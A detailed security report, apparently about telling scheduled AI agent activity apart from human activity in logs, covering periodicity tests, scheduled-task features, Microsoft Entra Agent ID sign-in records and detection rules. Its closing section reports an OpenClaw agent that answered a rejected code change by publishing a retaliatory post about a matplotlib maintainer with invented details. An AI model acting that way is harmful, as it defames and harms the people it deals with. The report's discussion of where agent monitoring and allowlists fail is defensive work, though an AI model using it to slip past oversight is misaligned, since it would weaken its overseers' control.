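R is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. The agent runs 48 times a day. If its start times vary with a standard deviation of one minute, R is about 0.98. For 48 events at random times, R averages about 0.13, because a few dozen random arrows rarely cancel out completely. A log containing both sets of 48 events would give an R of roughly 0.5.

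R is informative only if the circle's length matches the agent's period. On a 60-minute circle, the same agent's runs form two clusters on opposite sides, and R falls almost to 0. The Fourier test therefore has to come first, to find the period.

To sort individual events, Sanna Passino and Heard fitted a mixture model with two parts. One is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around the circle, for the regular events, and the other is flat, for everything else. If θ is the share of regular events and w(x) is the height of the bell curve at angle x, then

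probability that an event is regular = θ w(x) / [θ w(x) + (1 − θ)/2π]

The fitting starts with a guess at θ and the position and width of the curve. It calculates the probability that each event is regular, uses the results to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the values settle. In the mailbox example, with half the events coming from the agent, an event exactly on the agent's mark has a 92% probability of being regular. For an event three minutes away, the probability is 12%. The model assigns everything within about 2.2 minutes of the mark to the agent, including about 15% of the person's events, which fall there by chance.

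An extended version also uses the time of day. It assumes that polling continues at all hours and learns a daily pattern for the irregular events, so an ambiguous event at 3 p.m. is more likely to be human than one at 3 a.m. This partly helps with accounts that a person and an agent share, because the model learns the daily pattern mainly from events that don't fit the regular timing of the polling.

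This extra evidence creates a security risk. If the user is never active at 3 a.m., the model is more likely to attribute a 3 a.m. event to software, and could filter out a thief's connection at that hour along with the polling.

### Results on Imperial College traffic

Real logs rarely record which events were human, so Sanna Passino and Heard made a labelled test by merging two sets of connections from one machine. Over seven days, the machine made 32,865 connections to Dropbox, with a period of 55.66 seconds, and 4,779 connections to servers for the game Candy Crush, all during the day. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

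| | Angle only | Angle and time of day |
|---|---|---|
| Candy Crush events correctly labelled irregular | 2,386 (50%) | 2,948 (62%) |
| Dropbox events wrongly labelled irregular | 432 (1.3%) | 999 (3.0%) |
| Share of events labelled irregular that came from the game | 85% | 75% |

The first version of the model missed half of the game's events because Dropbox did not connect at exact intervals. This made the fitted curve so wide that the model attributed to Dropbox everything within about 14 seconds before or after the expected time, which is half of the 55.66-second cycle. Adding the time of day recovered some of the game's events but mislabelled more than twice as many Dropbox connections.

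For a security team, missing half of a person's activity is the more serious error. The remaining activity may still show roughly when that person was at work, but the filter could remove the one connection that would have exposed an intruder.

A second test used 7,583 connections from another machine to an Outlook email server, with a period of about 8 seconds. The extended model labelled 1,430 of them irregular, including some at night. The researchers suspected that the polling had more than one period or had shifted in phase. They ran the analysis again on those 1,430, which left 181 (2.4% of the original total) with a daily pattern that looked human.

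Nobody knew which Outlook connections a person had made, so the researchers judged the filter partly by whether the remaining events fell in the daytime. That is reasonable for reconstructing an ordinary working day, but real human activity at night would look like a filtering error.

### Scheduled tasks in commercial agents

Users can now create activity at regular times by asking an AI agent for it. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* gives the example of asking the agent to summarise unread emails every morning at 7 and archive the unimportant ones. Microsoft (2025) announced recurring prompts for its Copilot agents, and the feature became generally available in May 2026. OpenAI's *Automations* explains that users can set custom schedules for the programming agent Codex. The open-source agent OpenClaw also runs timed jobs.

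Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has three kinds of scheduled task. A loop repeats a prompt within an open session, a desktop task runs on the user's computer, and a cloud task runs on remote servers even when the user's laptop is closed. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* describes a similar remote service for office work. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists different limits for free and paying users.

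| Type of task | Shortest regular interval | What can change the start time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code loop | 1 minute | A delay of up to 30 minutes, or a wait while the agent is busy |
| Claude Code desktop task | 1 hour in the form, less on request | A delay of a few minutes, or a computer that is asleep |
| Claude Code cloud task | 1 hour | Runs set for exactly on the hour can start several minutes late |
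| ChatGPT task, paid plan | 1 hour | Exact times available |
| ChatGPT task, free plan | 1 day | A loose window, such as "morning" |

A delay blurs the regularity only if it varies. Anthropic delays most recurring tasks so that they don't all contact its servers at once, but a loop with evenly spaced runs starts the same number of minutes late each time. A loop that is always 14 minutes late has moved round the circle without spreading out. For an agent that runs every 30 minutes, different kinds of delay would have roughly these effects:

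| Start times | R for 48 runs |
|---|---|
| Always 14 minutes late | 1.00 |
| Late by a random 0 to 5 minutes | 0.95 |
| Late by a random 0 to 15 minutes | 0.64 |
| Unrelated to the clock | About 0.13 |

The time a model takes to respond affects when a run's later actions happen more than when its first one does. An agent might open its first message at 3:00 every night but finish at 3:02 one night and 3:09 another. Retries after a failure add events. Testing only the first action of each run removes most of this variation, provided the log shows where each run begins.

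Some agents wait for a fixed time after finishing a run, instead of starting at set times. If each run takes between two and six minutes and the agent then waits 30 minutes, its start times drift around the circle and R for those times tends to fall. Sanna Passino and Heard gave a second formula for such cases that replaces the time t with the gap since the previous event. This agent's starts would all be 32 to 36 minutes apart, and R for those gaps would be about 0.98.

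Neither formula helps much when the model chooses the interval, because the activity then has no fixed period. If a user sets up a Claude Code loop without specifying an interval, the model picks a delay between one minute and one hour after each run. It waits less time while a software build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending.

A missed run can also shift scheduled activity to an unusual hour. If the computer is asleep when a desktop task is due, Claude's desktop app starts one catch-up run when the computer wakes. Anthropic warns that a 9 a.m. task might run at 11 p.m. One late run has little effect on R over many days, but it could easily set off an off-hours alert.

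Event triggers can make an agent's timing look human. A Claude Code cloud task can start when a colleague proposes a change to shared code, and a ChatGPT task can start when an email arrives. OpenAI allows up to 30 such runs an hour and 720 a day across a user's tasks. Colleagues mostly send emails and propose code changes during the working day, so an agent that responds to them will be active mostly then too. Matching each run with the event that should have started it is a better test than time of day. A run without a matching email or code change needs another explanation.

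Daily tasks are also hard to distinguish from human activity because they give only seven events a week and people have daily habits too. On a 24-hour circle, an employee who logs on at 9 a.m. with a standard deviation of 30 minutes has an R of 0.99, almost the same as a punctual agent. The spread in minutes would separate them better than R. User 61999's start times had a spread of less than a minute.

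### Activity that is implausible for a person

Another approach is to check whether any person could have produced the activity, regardless of the account's history. Forty hours of activity without a break is implausible for one person, even if it happens every week. A temporal baseline would eventually treat that weekly pattern as normal.

In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) tested whether language models could make such judgements about logons. They set up a small network of virtual machines, including a monitored Linux computer and an attacker's machine. They prepared 75 scenarios from hundreds of logon events and rated each for severity from 0 to 5. They counted the 24 scenarios rated 0 or 1 as normal and the other 51 as anomalous.

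Each model received a scenario description and a list of seven cues. Several concerned timing: no breaks for sleep, unusually constant intervals, perfectly timed retries and actions too fast for a person. The other cues included impossible travel and changing internet addresses. The researchers compared the models with the alert rules of Wazuh, an open-source security system, and with a statistical anomaly detector in OpenSearch, a program for searching logs.

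| Method | Anomalies found (of 51) | Borderline anomalies found (of 20) | False positives (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Wazuh | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 3 | 0 |

Llama was right in 89.3% of scenarios, compared with 52.0% for Wazuh and 49.3% for OpenSearch. GPT-OSS did badly mainly because 53 of its 75 answers were not in the required format. It classified 21 of the other 22 correctly.

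The comparison gave the language models an advantage because they read summaries that already grouped related events, while Wazuh and OpenSearch worked from the logs. One summary described several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address, which is suspicious even without evidence about timing. Henshaw and Karmakar did not repeat the test without the seven cues, so it is unclear how much the timing cues contributed.

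Because 51 of the 75 scenarios were anomalies, a program that called everything anomalous would have been right 68% of the time, more often than Wazuh. If only 1 in 1,000 episodes were malicious and Llama kept the same error rates, about 1% of its alerts would be correct. This estimate is uncertain because Llama's false positive rate is based on only 24 normal scenarios, two of which it flagged.

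The severity scale is a problem for using this method on agents. It counts legitimate system behaviour as normal, but a rating of 3 covers behaviour that strongly suggests "automation or misuse", and a rating of 4 covers malicious or automated activity. An authorised agent that works through the night at constant intervals fits several of the cues, and a model that is given only a description of the agent's logons has no information about whether somebody asked for the work.

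### Malware that runs on a schedule

Regular timing is good evidence of automated activity, but malicious software can be just as regular. Heard and colleagues pointed out that infected machines often contact their controllers at regular intervals, which security researchers call beaconing. Malware that contacts its controller every 30 minutes has the same high R as an agent that checks for mail every 30 minutes. Sanna Passino and Heard noted that their filter separates regular events from irregular ones and does not determine whether either kind is malicious.

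Analysts studying human behaviour therefore exclude the regular links, while those looking for malware examine them, starting with the ones that have no legitimate explanation. The destination often shows that a link is legitimate. At Imperial, a machine contacting Dropbox every 56 seconds was unremarkable, but equally regular contact with an unknown server would deserve attention.

Malware can also vary its timing. Adding a random delay of up to 15 minutes to a 30-minute beacon would lower R to about 0.64, still well above the 0.13 expected from random timing after one day. Completely random intervals would defeat the test. A hijacked agent does not need to vary its timing, because it starts on its normal schedule and may connect only to its usual services.

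### Allowlists for scheduled work

A security team can use a register of scheduled tasks as an allowlist, a list of activities exempt from alerts. The risk depends on what each entry exempts. Suppose an entry exempts everything an account does during a nightly 10-minute task. The task takes up 0.7% of the day, so a thief who uses a stolen token at a random time is unlikely to benefit from the exemption, but the entry would hide any hijacking during the task.

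More frequent tasks also give thieves more time to use an account without triggering alerts. If an agent runs for five minutes every 30 minutes, the periods exempt from alerts add up to four hours a day, whereas exempting the whole account would remove its alerts entirely.

A narrower entry specifies what the task should do. For a nightly summary, it might allow the agent to read up to 100 messages and send one summary to the sponsoring user. Forwarding a message to an outside address would then raise an alert, even at the scheduled time. The entry would still miss a thief who only read mail during the run, or a hijacked agent that put false information in the summary.

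The default settings of some products make broad exemptions riskier. A new Claude Code cloud task includes all of the user's connected services unless the user removes some, and the agent can write to those services as well as read from them. A task that looks like a nightly report may therefore be able to post messages or change records. Anthropic also notes that these actions appear under the user's own identity in services such as GitHub and Slack, so investigators cannot use the name in a service's log to tell whether the task or the person acted.

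A security team could exempt activity only when it matches a run in the agent product's own records. This would account for a task scheduled for 9 a.m. that ran at 11 p.m., without exempting all evening activity. But these records show only that a run took place. In the history of a Claude Code cloud task, "Succeeded" means that the session ended without a reported failure, not that the agent did what the user wanted.

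A recorded run may also have started without the user. Anyone who holds the secret token for a cloud task's web address can start the task and send text with the request. Anthropic labels that text as untrusted and instructs Claude not to follow it unless the task's prompt says otherwise. This limits what someone with a stolen token can do, but the run would still appear in the history. The team would need to check what triggered the run as well as when it began.

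Exemptions should also end when the scheduled task does. Recurring loops in Claude Code expire after seven days, so a permanent allowlist entry for one would continue to exempt activity in that time slot after the authorised task had ended.

Approval steps can catch some of the activity an allowlist hides. ChatGPT may pause a task for the user's approval before it sends a message or changes data in another service. Google's Gemini also asks for confirmation before some sensitive actions, but Google warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended task if a scheduled action runs while they are offline. Google advises against scheduling important or sensitive work.

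## Linking agent actions to user sessions in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

When an agent works under its user's name, an investigator cannot tell from the name in a log which of the two acted. Microsoft addresses this by giving agents their own identities. Many organisations manage accounts and sign-ins through Microsoft Entra, which Entra Agent ID extends to AI agents. Microsoft released the platform for general use in April 2026, according to Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). An investigator can often use its logs to find out which agent acted, on whose behalf and from which sign-in, but it is harder to establish whether the user was still present.

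### Blueprints, agent identities and sponsors

An organisation starts with an agent identity blueprint, a template for agents that share a purpose and need similar permissions. It uses the blueprint to create agent identities, the accounts under which individual agents act. The blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identity holds the permissions (Compass Security, 2026), so an agent's software first signs in as the blueprint and then obtains a token for the agent.

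If a company created 40 mailbox assistants from one blueprint, a thief who stole a single blueprint secret (a password for software) would be able to sign in as any of the 40, at any hour. Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a monitoring company, warns that linking one registration to many identities can increase the damage from a compromise, and recommends using fewer secrets to authenticate blueprints.

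An organisation can add an agent's user account for an agent that also needs a mailbox or access to Teams, Microsoft's chat program. The account works much like an employee's, but it belongs to one agent identity and has no password or other credential of its own.

Agents can have owners, who manage them, as well as sponsors. A sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or an administrator can turn it back on, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a website's record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. This suits an alert at 3 a.m., because a sponsor can stop the agent from home, and if that turns out to be a mistake, the only loss is the work the agent would have done by morning. Microsoft is also previewing policies that set a minimum number of sponsors, which would help ensure that there is someone to call.

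### Three ways for an agent to sign in

In the autonomous flow, the agent acts under its own identity and with its own permissions, and no user takes part in the sign-in. The blueprint signs in, Entra issues a token for the agent identity, and the agent uses that token to access a service such as a file store.

The on-behalf-of flow is Microsoft's version of delegated access. A user signs in and consents to the agent acting for them. To use a mail service, for example, the agent must exchange the user's token for one that the service accepts, because Entra issued the original for a different recipient. The agent can then do only what both its own permissions and the user's allow.

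An agent with its own user account goes through one more token exchange. The blueprint obtains a token for the agent identity, and the agent identity obtains one for the linked user account. The agent can then post in Teams under that account's name, again without anyone signing in.

Microsoft's logs have no field that identifies the flow, but Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary tried all three flows in May 2026 and worked out how to tell them apart. The table combines his criteria with the values in his published records. A service principal is an account for software, and a non-interactive sign-in needs no input from a person.

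| | Autonomous | On behalf of a user | Agent's user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log that holds the sign-in | Service principal sign-ins | Non-interactive user sign-ins | Non-interactive user sign-ins |
| agentType | agenticAppInstance | agenticAppInstance | agenticAppInstance |
| agentSubjectType | notAgentic | notAgentic | agentIDuser |
| SessionId in the activity record | Empty | Filled | Filled |
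| Did a person sign in? | No | Yes, perhaps long before | No |

A missing user session is normal in the autonomous flow and is not good evidence that nobody asked for the work. Shamir (2026) points out in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* that an agent does not necessarily act as the identity that invokes it. An employee could ask an autonomous agent for a report and watch it work while the log showed only the agent.

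The agent's user account can cause the opposite mistake. The account's activity record has a session ID even though no person has signed in, so a rule that treats any session ID as a sign that a user is present would count the agent as supervised.

Delegated access is therefore the only flow in which the user's absence is informative. Even there, the session ID is likely to be present because it comes from the user's earlier sign-in, so a security team learns more from how long ago the user was last active than from whether the session ID is missing.

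This applies only to agents that Entra recognises as agents. Petri's *The Agents Entra Can’t See* argues that the bigger risk comes from agents that operate through employees' ordinary identities and trusted devices. Their actions look like the employee's own, and none of the fields in the table would tell them apart.

### Tracing an autonomous action through the logs

In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber began with an autonomous agent called Agent001, which belonged to a development blueprint. He had it add a secret to a production blueprint. Anyone who knew that secret could then sign in as any agent created from the production blueprint. Agent001 could add the secret only because it had a powerful permission that Graeber thought no agent should have.

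The logs gave this sequence for 7 May 2026, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:39:27 | The development blueprint signs in with an existing secret |
| 17:39:28 | Entra issues a token to Agent001 |
| 17:41:25 | Agent001 sends the request to add a secret |
| 17:42:24 | The audit log records the new secret |

Graeber gives the time from the agent's sign-in to the audit record as 56 seconds, but by these timestamps it was 2 minutes and 56 seconds.

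An investigator would probably start from the audit record, since that is where the change appears, and work backwards:

1. The audit record contains Agent001's name and ID, the name of the production blueprint and the ID of the new secret. It has no internet address and no ID for a session or token.
2. The investigator searches the activity log of Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change Microsoft data, for a suitable request by the same agent at about the same time. Graeber found one from 59 seconds earlier. Its SessionId field was empty, but it did contain the internet address and the permission that the agent had used.
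3. The activity record also has a field called SignInActivityId. Its value was identical to the UniqueTokenIdentifier in one sign-in record, which links the request to a particular token.
4. The sign-in record identifies Agent001 as an agent and gives the ID of its blueprint. With that ID, the investigator can look for the blueprint's own sign-in, which took place one second earlier.

The link in step 3 is exact, but the match in step 2 is inferred from the time and the agent's ID, and Graeber warns that such inferences can always be wrong. If the agent had added ten secrets in the same minute, there would have been ten possible matches.

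Graeber's own published records may contain an example. The web address in the activity record includes the ID of the development blueprint, but the audit record lists the production one. Graeber does not comment on the difference. He may have made a mistake when preparing the article, or the two records may describe different requests. If both records included a shared token or request ID, readers could tell which explanation is right.

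The activity record had no session ID. The agent's sign-in record had one, and the blueprint's sign-in record from one second earlier had a different one. Neither ID belonged to a person, so a team could not trace either one to a user.

The ID of the new secret gives investigators a better lead than the time of the attack. When a blueprint signs in with a secret, the sign-in record includes that secret's ID, so investigators can search for every later sign-in that used the new secret, regardless of the time of day.

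### Gaps in the audit record

The audit record had a more basic fault. Its agentType field described Agent001 as "notAgentic", and its blueprintId field was empty. Graeber suggested that Microsoft might not have finished this part because Agent ID was still in public preview, but that does not seem to be the explanation, because the general release came in April, the month before his test.

Microsoft tells administrators to use agentType to find agents in the audit log, and says that any value other than notAgentic means an agent was involved. A team that followed this advice in May would have missed Agent001's action. The documentation describes how the fields should work, not whether Microsoft has corrected the values. An administrator can check by having a test agent make a harmless change and reading the resulting record.

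The lack of a direct link seems likely to last longer. Microsoft's list of changes to the audit format includes the agent's type, its blueprint and the performer of an action, but no token or session ID. By early November 2026, Microsoft had added guides to investigating autonomous and interactive agent sign-ins, with advice on correlating the logs. The guides should make matching easier, but an investigator who starts from an audit record apparently still has to match by time and agent ID.

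Older alert rules may also miss agent sign-ins that are in the logs, because the rules do not recognise the new agent types, according to Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic*. The guidance gives "agent ID user" as the type for agent identities in the service principal log, but Graeber's records have agenticAppInstance. A rule copied from the guidance might therefore match nothing, so a team should take the value from its own logs.

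### Why an open session does not prove presence

Linking the agent's actions to a user session worked much better in Graeber's test of delegated access. On 8 May, Agent001 sent an email from Graeber's own mailbox to an outside address, with the subject "Here is your invoice". The mail, activity and sign-in records all had the same session ID and token ID, so an investigator could trace the email to one user session.

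However, the sign-in record did not show that Graeber was at his computer. Entra classed the sign-in as non-interactive. It required a second check, such as a phone prompt, but recorded that check as "previously satisfied" because the token already contained proof of an earlier check. The record would probably look the same if he had left his computer after giving his consent.

Token theft can also make an absent user look present, as unlocked laptops and refresh tokens can. A thief who copies a token may produce records with the victim's session ID, because the ID belongs to the sign-in the token came from. The open session would then make the thief's activity look more legitimate.

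An old sign-in is equally weak evidence that the user is away. Many people sign in once in the morning and work until evening without having to sign in again. Someone can also direct an agent from another device, such as a phone, while the office computer is idle.

Graeber's remaining test shows how misleading the session field can be by itself. An agent with its own user account, "Mr. Roboto", posted a link in a Teams channel. Graeber found the same session ID in the message, activity and sign-in records, as he had for the delegated email. But such an account has no credentials, so it never signs in interactively. A rule that measured the time since the account's last interactive sign-in would find none and might attribute every message to an agent whose user was away.

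### A rule based on time since the user was last active

A security team can combine these records in a rule for delegated actions. The point values below are invented, so the team would need to adjust them to its own logs.

1. **Take a delegated action.** Check that the sign-in is in the non-interactive user log, with agenticAppInstance as the agentType and notAgentic as the agentSubjectType. Leave actions from the other two flows to different rules.
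2. **Find the user's last activity.** Take the latest interactive sign-in or other sign of the person, such as unlocking a company laptop. Exclude everything the agent did under the user's name, since an agent that checks mail every half-hour would otherwise make its user seem permanently active.
3. **Measure the gap** between that activity and the agent's action. Give 0 points for less than 30 minutes, 1 for 30 minutes to 4 hours, 2 for 4 to 12 hours and 3 for anything longer.
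4. **Check for a registered task.** If a scheduled task covers this agent, this time and this kind of action, reduce the gap points to 0.
5. **Score the action.** Multiply the gap points by the action's sensitivity: 1 for reading, 2 for changing data or sending a message inside the organisation, and 4 for deleting data, changing permissions or sending anything outside. Raise an alert at a score of 4 or more.

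Consider an employee who signs in at 8:55 a.m. and last touches the laptop at 5:58 p.m. The mailbox assistant takes three actions with the employee's permissions:

| | Email to a customer at 2:20 p.m. | Summary sent to the employee at 3:00 a.m. | Message forwarded outside at 3:04 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's last activity | Typing at 2:10 p.m. | Laptop use at 5:58 p.m. | Laptop use at 5:58 p.m. |
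| Gap | 10 minutes | 9 hours 2 minutes | 9 hours 6 minutes |
| Gap points | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Registered task? | No | Yes, so points fall to 0 | No, the task covers only the summary |
| Sensitivity | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Alert | No | No | Yes |

The customer email shows why the rule needs more than sign-in records. The employee's last interactive sign-in was 5 hours and 25 minutes before the email. If the rule used only that record, it would give the email a score of 8, the same as the message forwarded at night. A team without records from laptops or other devices would get an alert like this on most busy afternoons.

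The forwarded message came from the same run as the summary, so it can be detected only if the register entry is narrow. Without a register, the rule would also have flagged the summary, with a score of 4.

If the assistant emails a customer while the employee is at a 45-minute lunch, the score is 4 and the team gets an alert. Raising the threshold to 5 would prevent this alert, but the rule would also miss an unregistered change to internal data at 3 a.m. Reading never scores more than 3, so a thief could copy the whole mailbox without triggering an alert. A team that handles confidential mail would want a higher sensitivity for bulk reading.

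The rule would also have missed Graeber's invoice email. The audit log shows that he consented to the agent's access at 15:06:23 and that the agent sent the email at 15:27:05. His last activity was therefore at most 20 minutes and 42 seconds before the email, so the rule would have given it 0 gap points whatever it contained. Detecting an agent that follows a stranger's instructions while its user is at the keyboard requires checking the recipient or the content.

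#### Choosing the right timestamp

The gap also depends on which timestamp the rule uses. The sign-in behind the invoice email has three: the token's stated issue time (15:21:45), the sign-in record's creation time (15:26:45), and a third that is apparently when the log processed the record (15:28:55). In the other two tests, the sign-in record was also created five minutes after the token's stated issue time.

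A few minutes could move an action across the 30-minute limit, though they hardly matter to a nine-hour gap. They also affect when the rule can run. If the third timestamp is the processing time, the sign-in record reached the log almost two minutes after the agent had sent the email. A rule that ran at the moment of sending might find no sign-in and wrongly flag the action as having no session. Waiting several minutes would avoid this but delay the alert.

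### Microsoft's built-in risk detections

Entra already looks for suspicious agents through a feature called ID Protection. As of May 2026, Microsoft listed six detections for agents:

| Detection | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to reach resources it does not usually use |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach resources it has no permission for |
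| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra considers risky |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator marks the agent as compromised |
| Microsoft Entra threat intelligence | The activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft |

None of these six detections used the hour of the day or the user's absence. All were "offline", meaning they ran after the event. An administrator could set a policy to block agents that Entra had flagged, but it could not stop the action that led to the flag.

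Agent001's new secret would have been hard to catch with these detections. Three of them would not have applied because the agent signed in once, its request succeeded and no user was involved. Unfamiliar resource access might have applied if the agent had a long enough history for Entra to establish its usual access.

Microsoft revised the feature and removed its preview label on 17 June 2026, so the May list may not exactly match the current product. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a daily record of edits to Microsoft's manuals, shows two changes that affect monitoring of absent users.

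Learning Mode suppresses behavioural alerts for agents without enough recorded activity, which should reduce false positives when an organisation introduces a new agent. It also applies after periods of inactivity, which is more worrying because the Berkeley intruder of 1986 preferred unused accounts. Alongside Learning Mode, Microsoft runs a separate detection to catch malicious behaviour early in an agent's life, but it is unclear from the description whether this also covers an old agent that becomes active again.

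A policy that Microsoft was previewing by November would limit this risk. It notifies owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. A thief could still start using an agent that had been idle for two months. The policy would also disable an agent that prepared a report once a year, unless the agent had an exemption.

The June revision also attributes risky activity in the on-behalf-of flow to the user instead of the agent. Microsoft made this change so that administrators can deal with the compromised user session without interrupting the agent for everyone else. The agent detections now apply specifically to autonomous activity.

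For delegated access, where the user's absence is informative, a team has to check the risk reports for users and probably write its own rule to flag agent actions during gaps in the user's sessions. Entra's access policies for agent identities do not apply to on-behalf-of traffic, so a policy that blocks risky agents would not stop the mailbox assistant from forwarding mail under the employee's permissions. The team would have to act on the employee's session or disable the agent completely.

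Organisations can use their own logs to see which detections their agents trigger and how late those detections arrive. Microsoft's documented log format for agent risk events has separate fields for the type of detection, the time of the activity and the time of detection. Another field allows the values "realtime" and "nearRealtime" as well as "offline", so the format can record faster detections, though that does not mean Microsoft has introduced any.

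### Should alerts depend on an agent's hours?

Other Microsoft guidance does recommend monitoring what time agents act. *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* advises organisations to write their own rules for behaviour that the built-in ones cannot identify as unusual, such as an agent identity calling other software outside its normal hours. The guidance rates the effort as medium, because a team has to define normal behaviour for its agents and test the thresholds on real data.

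The objection that agents can legitimately run at any hour is a strong argument against applying office hours to every agent. Microsoft's example refers to the agent's own normal hours, though, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a particular agent has normal hours.

One can estimate how useful an hour-based rule is for an autonomous agent by assuming that a thief uses a stolen blueprint secret at a random time of the week. The figures for harmless work are invented.

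| Agent | Normal hours | Chance that the theft falls outside them | Share of harmless work outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly report | 3:00 to 3:20 a.m. every day | 98.6% | 3.2% (one extra run a month) |
| Agent that answers one office's requests | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday | 70% | 5% |
| Customer-service agent | All hours | 0% | 0% |

For the nightly report, the theft is about 31 times as likely as a harmless run to fall outside normal hours. One false positive a month is a small drawback for a signal this strong, and the team can avoid it if the sponsor registers the extra run. Microsoft's advice is sound for such an agent, even though the agent works at 3 a.m. with no user session.

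The ratio for the office's agent is 14, which is still useful. It would fall quickly if the company opened a branch in another time zone or let the agent start long jobs in the evening. An agent's user account in Teams would probably behave similarly, because its active hours depend on when colleagues message it.

The objection is decisive for the customer-service agent, which falls under Anderson's limit. The team would do better to look at what the agent opens and where its requests come from.

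An hour-based rule adds little in the on-behalf-of flow, even for an agent that usually acts at the same hours. If an employee works late and asks the mailbox assistant for help at 11 p.m., the hour is unusual, but the session-gap rule correctly doesn't flag the action because the employee was active a few minutes earlier. The session-gap rule does flag the assistant if it starts forwarding mail at 2 p.m., a normal hour, when the employee left at noon.

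To detect a thief using a stolen secret, Graeber also suggests checking the IP address and the name of the connecting software, which he expects to vary less for agents than for people. This check works at any hour, but it needs the address from which the request was sent. In his tests with Teams and email, only the activity and sign-in logs contained that address, while the message records contained one belonging to Microsoft.

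## The MJ Rathbun agent and its 59 hours of continuous activity

An organisation that runs an agent can search its own sign-in records, but an outsider can usually see only the agent's public actions. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent. The times of its actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss changes, showed that it had been active for 59 hours without a night's break.

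### The rejected code

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts about the incident, Shambaugh explained that matplotlib had received a surge of poor contributions written with AI. The project therefore required a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understood it. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which presented itself as a scientific programmer named MJ Rathbun, proposed a change that would make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh saw that the account belonged to an AI agent and closed the request.

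Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the proposal addressed a task labelled "Good first issue", a label for tasks meant as practice for newcomers. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task than he would have needed to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, regardless of who wrote it.

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched his past contributions and looked online for personal information about him, and it presented some invented details as fact. It later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

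### How OpenClaw keeps an agent working

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers or on rented servers. OpenClaw connects a language model, usually from an outside provider, to tools such as a browser and a command line. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined a version from early February 2026 in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. Its central program, the gateway, runs continuously and carries messages between the user and the agent through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp.

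The gateway also runs timed jobs, OpenClaw's version of scheduled tasks:

1. The user or the agent creates a job, which consists of a message and a time. The job can run once, at a fixed interval or on a calendar pattern. An example in the documentation from OpenClaw asks for a summary of overnight updates at 7 a.m. Los Angeles time.
2. The gateway saves the job to disk.
3. When the job is due, the gateway wakes the agent and gives it the saved message.
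4. The agent reads its instruction files, including SOUL.md, which describes its personality. It then chooses tools and does the work.
5. The gateway records the run and waits for the next job.

In early 2026 OpenClaw also had a "heartbeat", which by default woke the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, according to *Form Without Function* (2026). *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports on OpenClaw agents that were woken every 20 minutes and ran about 400 sessions each in a week, out of a possible 504. The researchers restarted some failed sessions by hand, so even this regular series included runs that a person had started.

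It is harder to keep a register of scheduled tasks when an agent can create its own jobs. When Gruber and Hilgert repeatedly asked their agent for the same reminder, it sometimes created a timed job and sometimes edited the heartbeat checklist instead. A security team that read only the list of jobs would have missed the reminders in the checklist.

### What the GitHub timestamps showed

Shambaugh asked his readers for statistics on the agent's activity, and Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to compile them. Shambaugh followed Lehmann's instructions to collect and publish a fuller set of data. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning (apparently 10 to 13 February). It published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch.

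A check for continuous activity takes little more than subtraction:

1. Put the account's public actions in order of time.
2. Subtract each time from the next to get the gaps.
3. Find the longest gap.
4. Compare it with the shortest sleep that a person could plausibly manage, say four hours a night.

The stretch from Tuesday evening to Friday morning includes three nights. One person might work through a single night to finish a piece of code, but is very unlikely to work steadily through three in a row. Shambaugh considered the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is at least good evidence that software was producing the activity, although a team working in shifts would also leave no gap.

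Like other tests for activity implausible for a person, this check needs no account history. It also doesn't require knowing the time zone, because the lack of a nightly break is visible in any time zone. Shambaugh did not know where the agent's operator lived, so he could not have said which hours were unusual for that person.

The reverse inference is much weaker, because a long gap in activity does not show that a person was asleep. For example, OpenClaw users can now give a recurring check its own active hours, according to OpenClaw's *Automation*. An agent allowed to run only between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. has a ten-hour gap every night.

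Gaps also appear by chance when an account acts rarely. If actions come at random times at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that a particular six-hour period has no actions is e^(−6r). This is about 0.25% for an account that averages one action an hour and 13.5% for one that averages one every three hours, so an agent that acts rarely will often seem to have slept.

### What continuous activity cannot show

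The 59 hours of activity are weak evidence of who decided to attack Shambaugh. The operator could have written instructions to retaliate before those hours began, or sent the agent one message during them, which might take ten seconds and would leave no trace on GitHub. An operator who slept eight hours on each of the three nights would still have been awake for 35 of the 59 hours.

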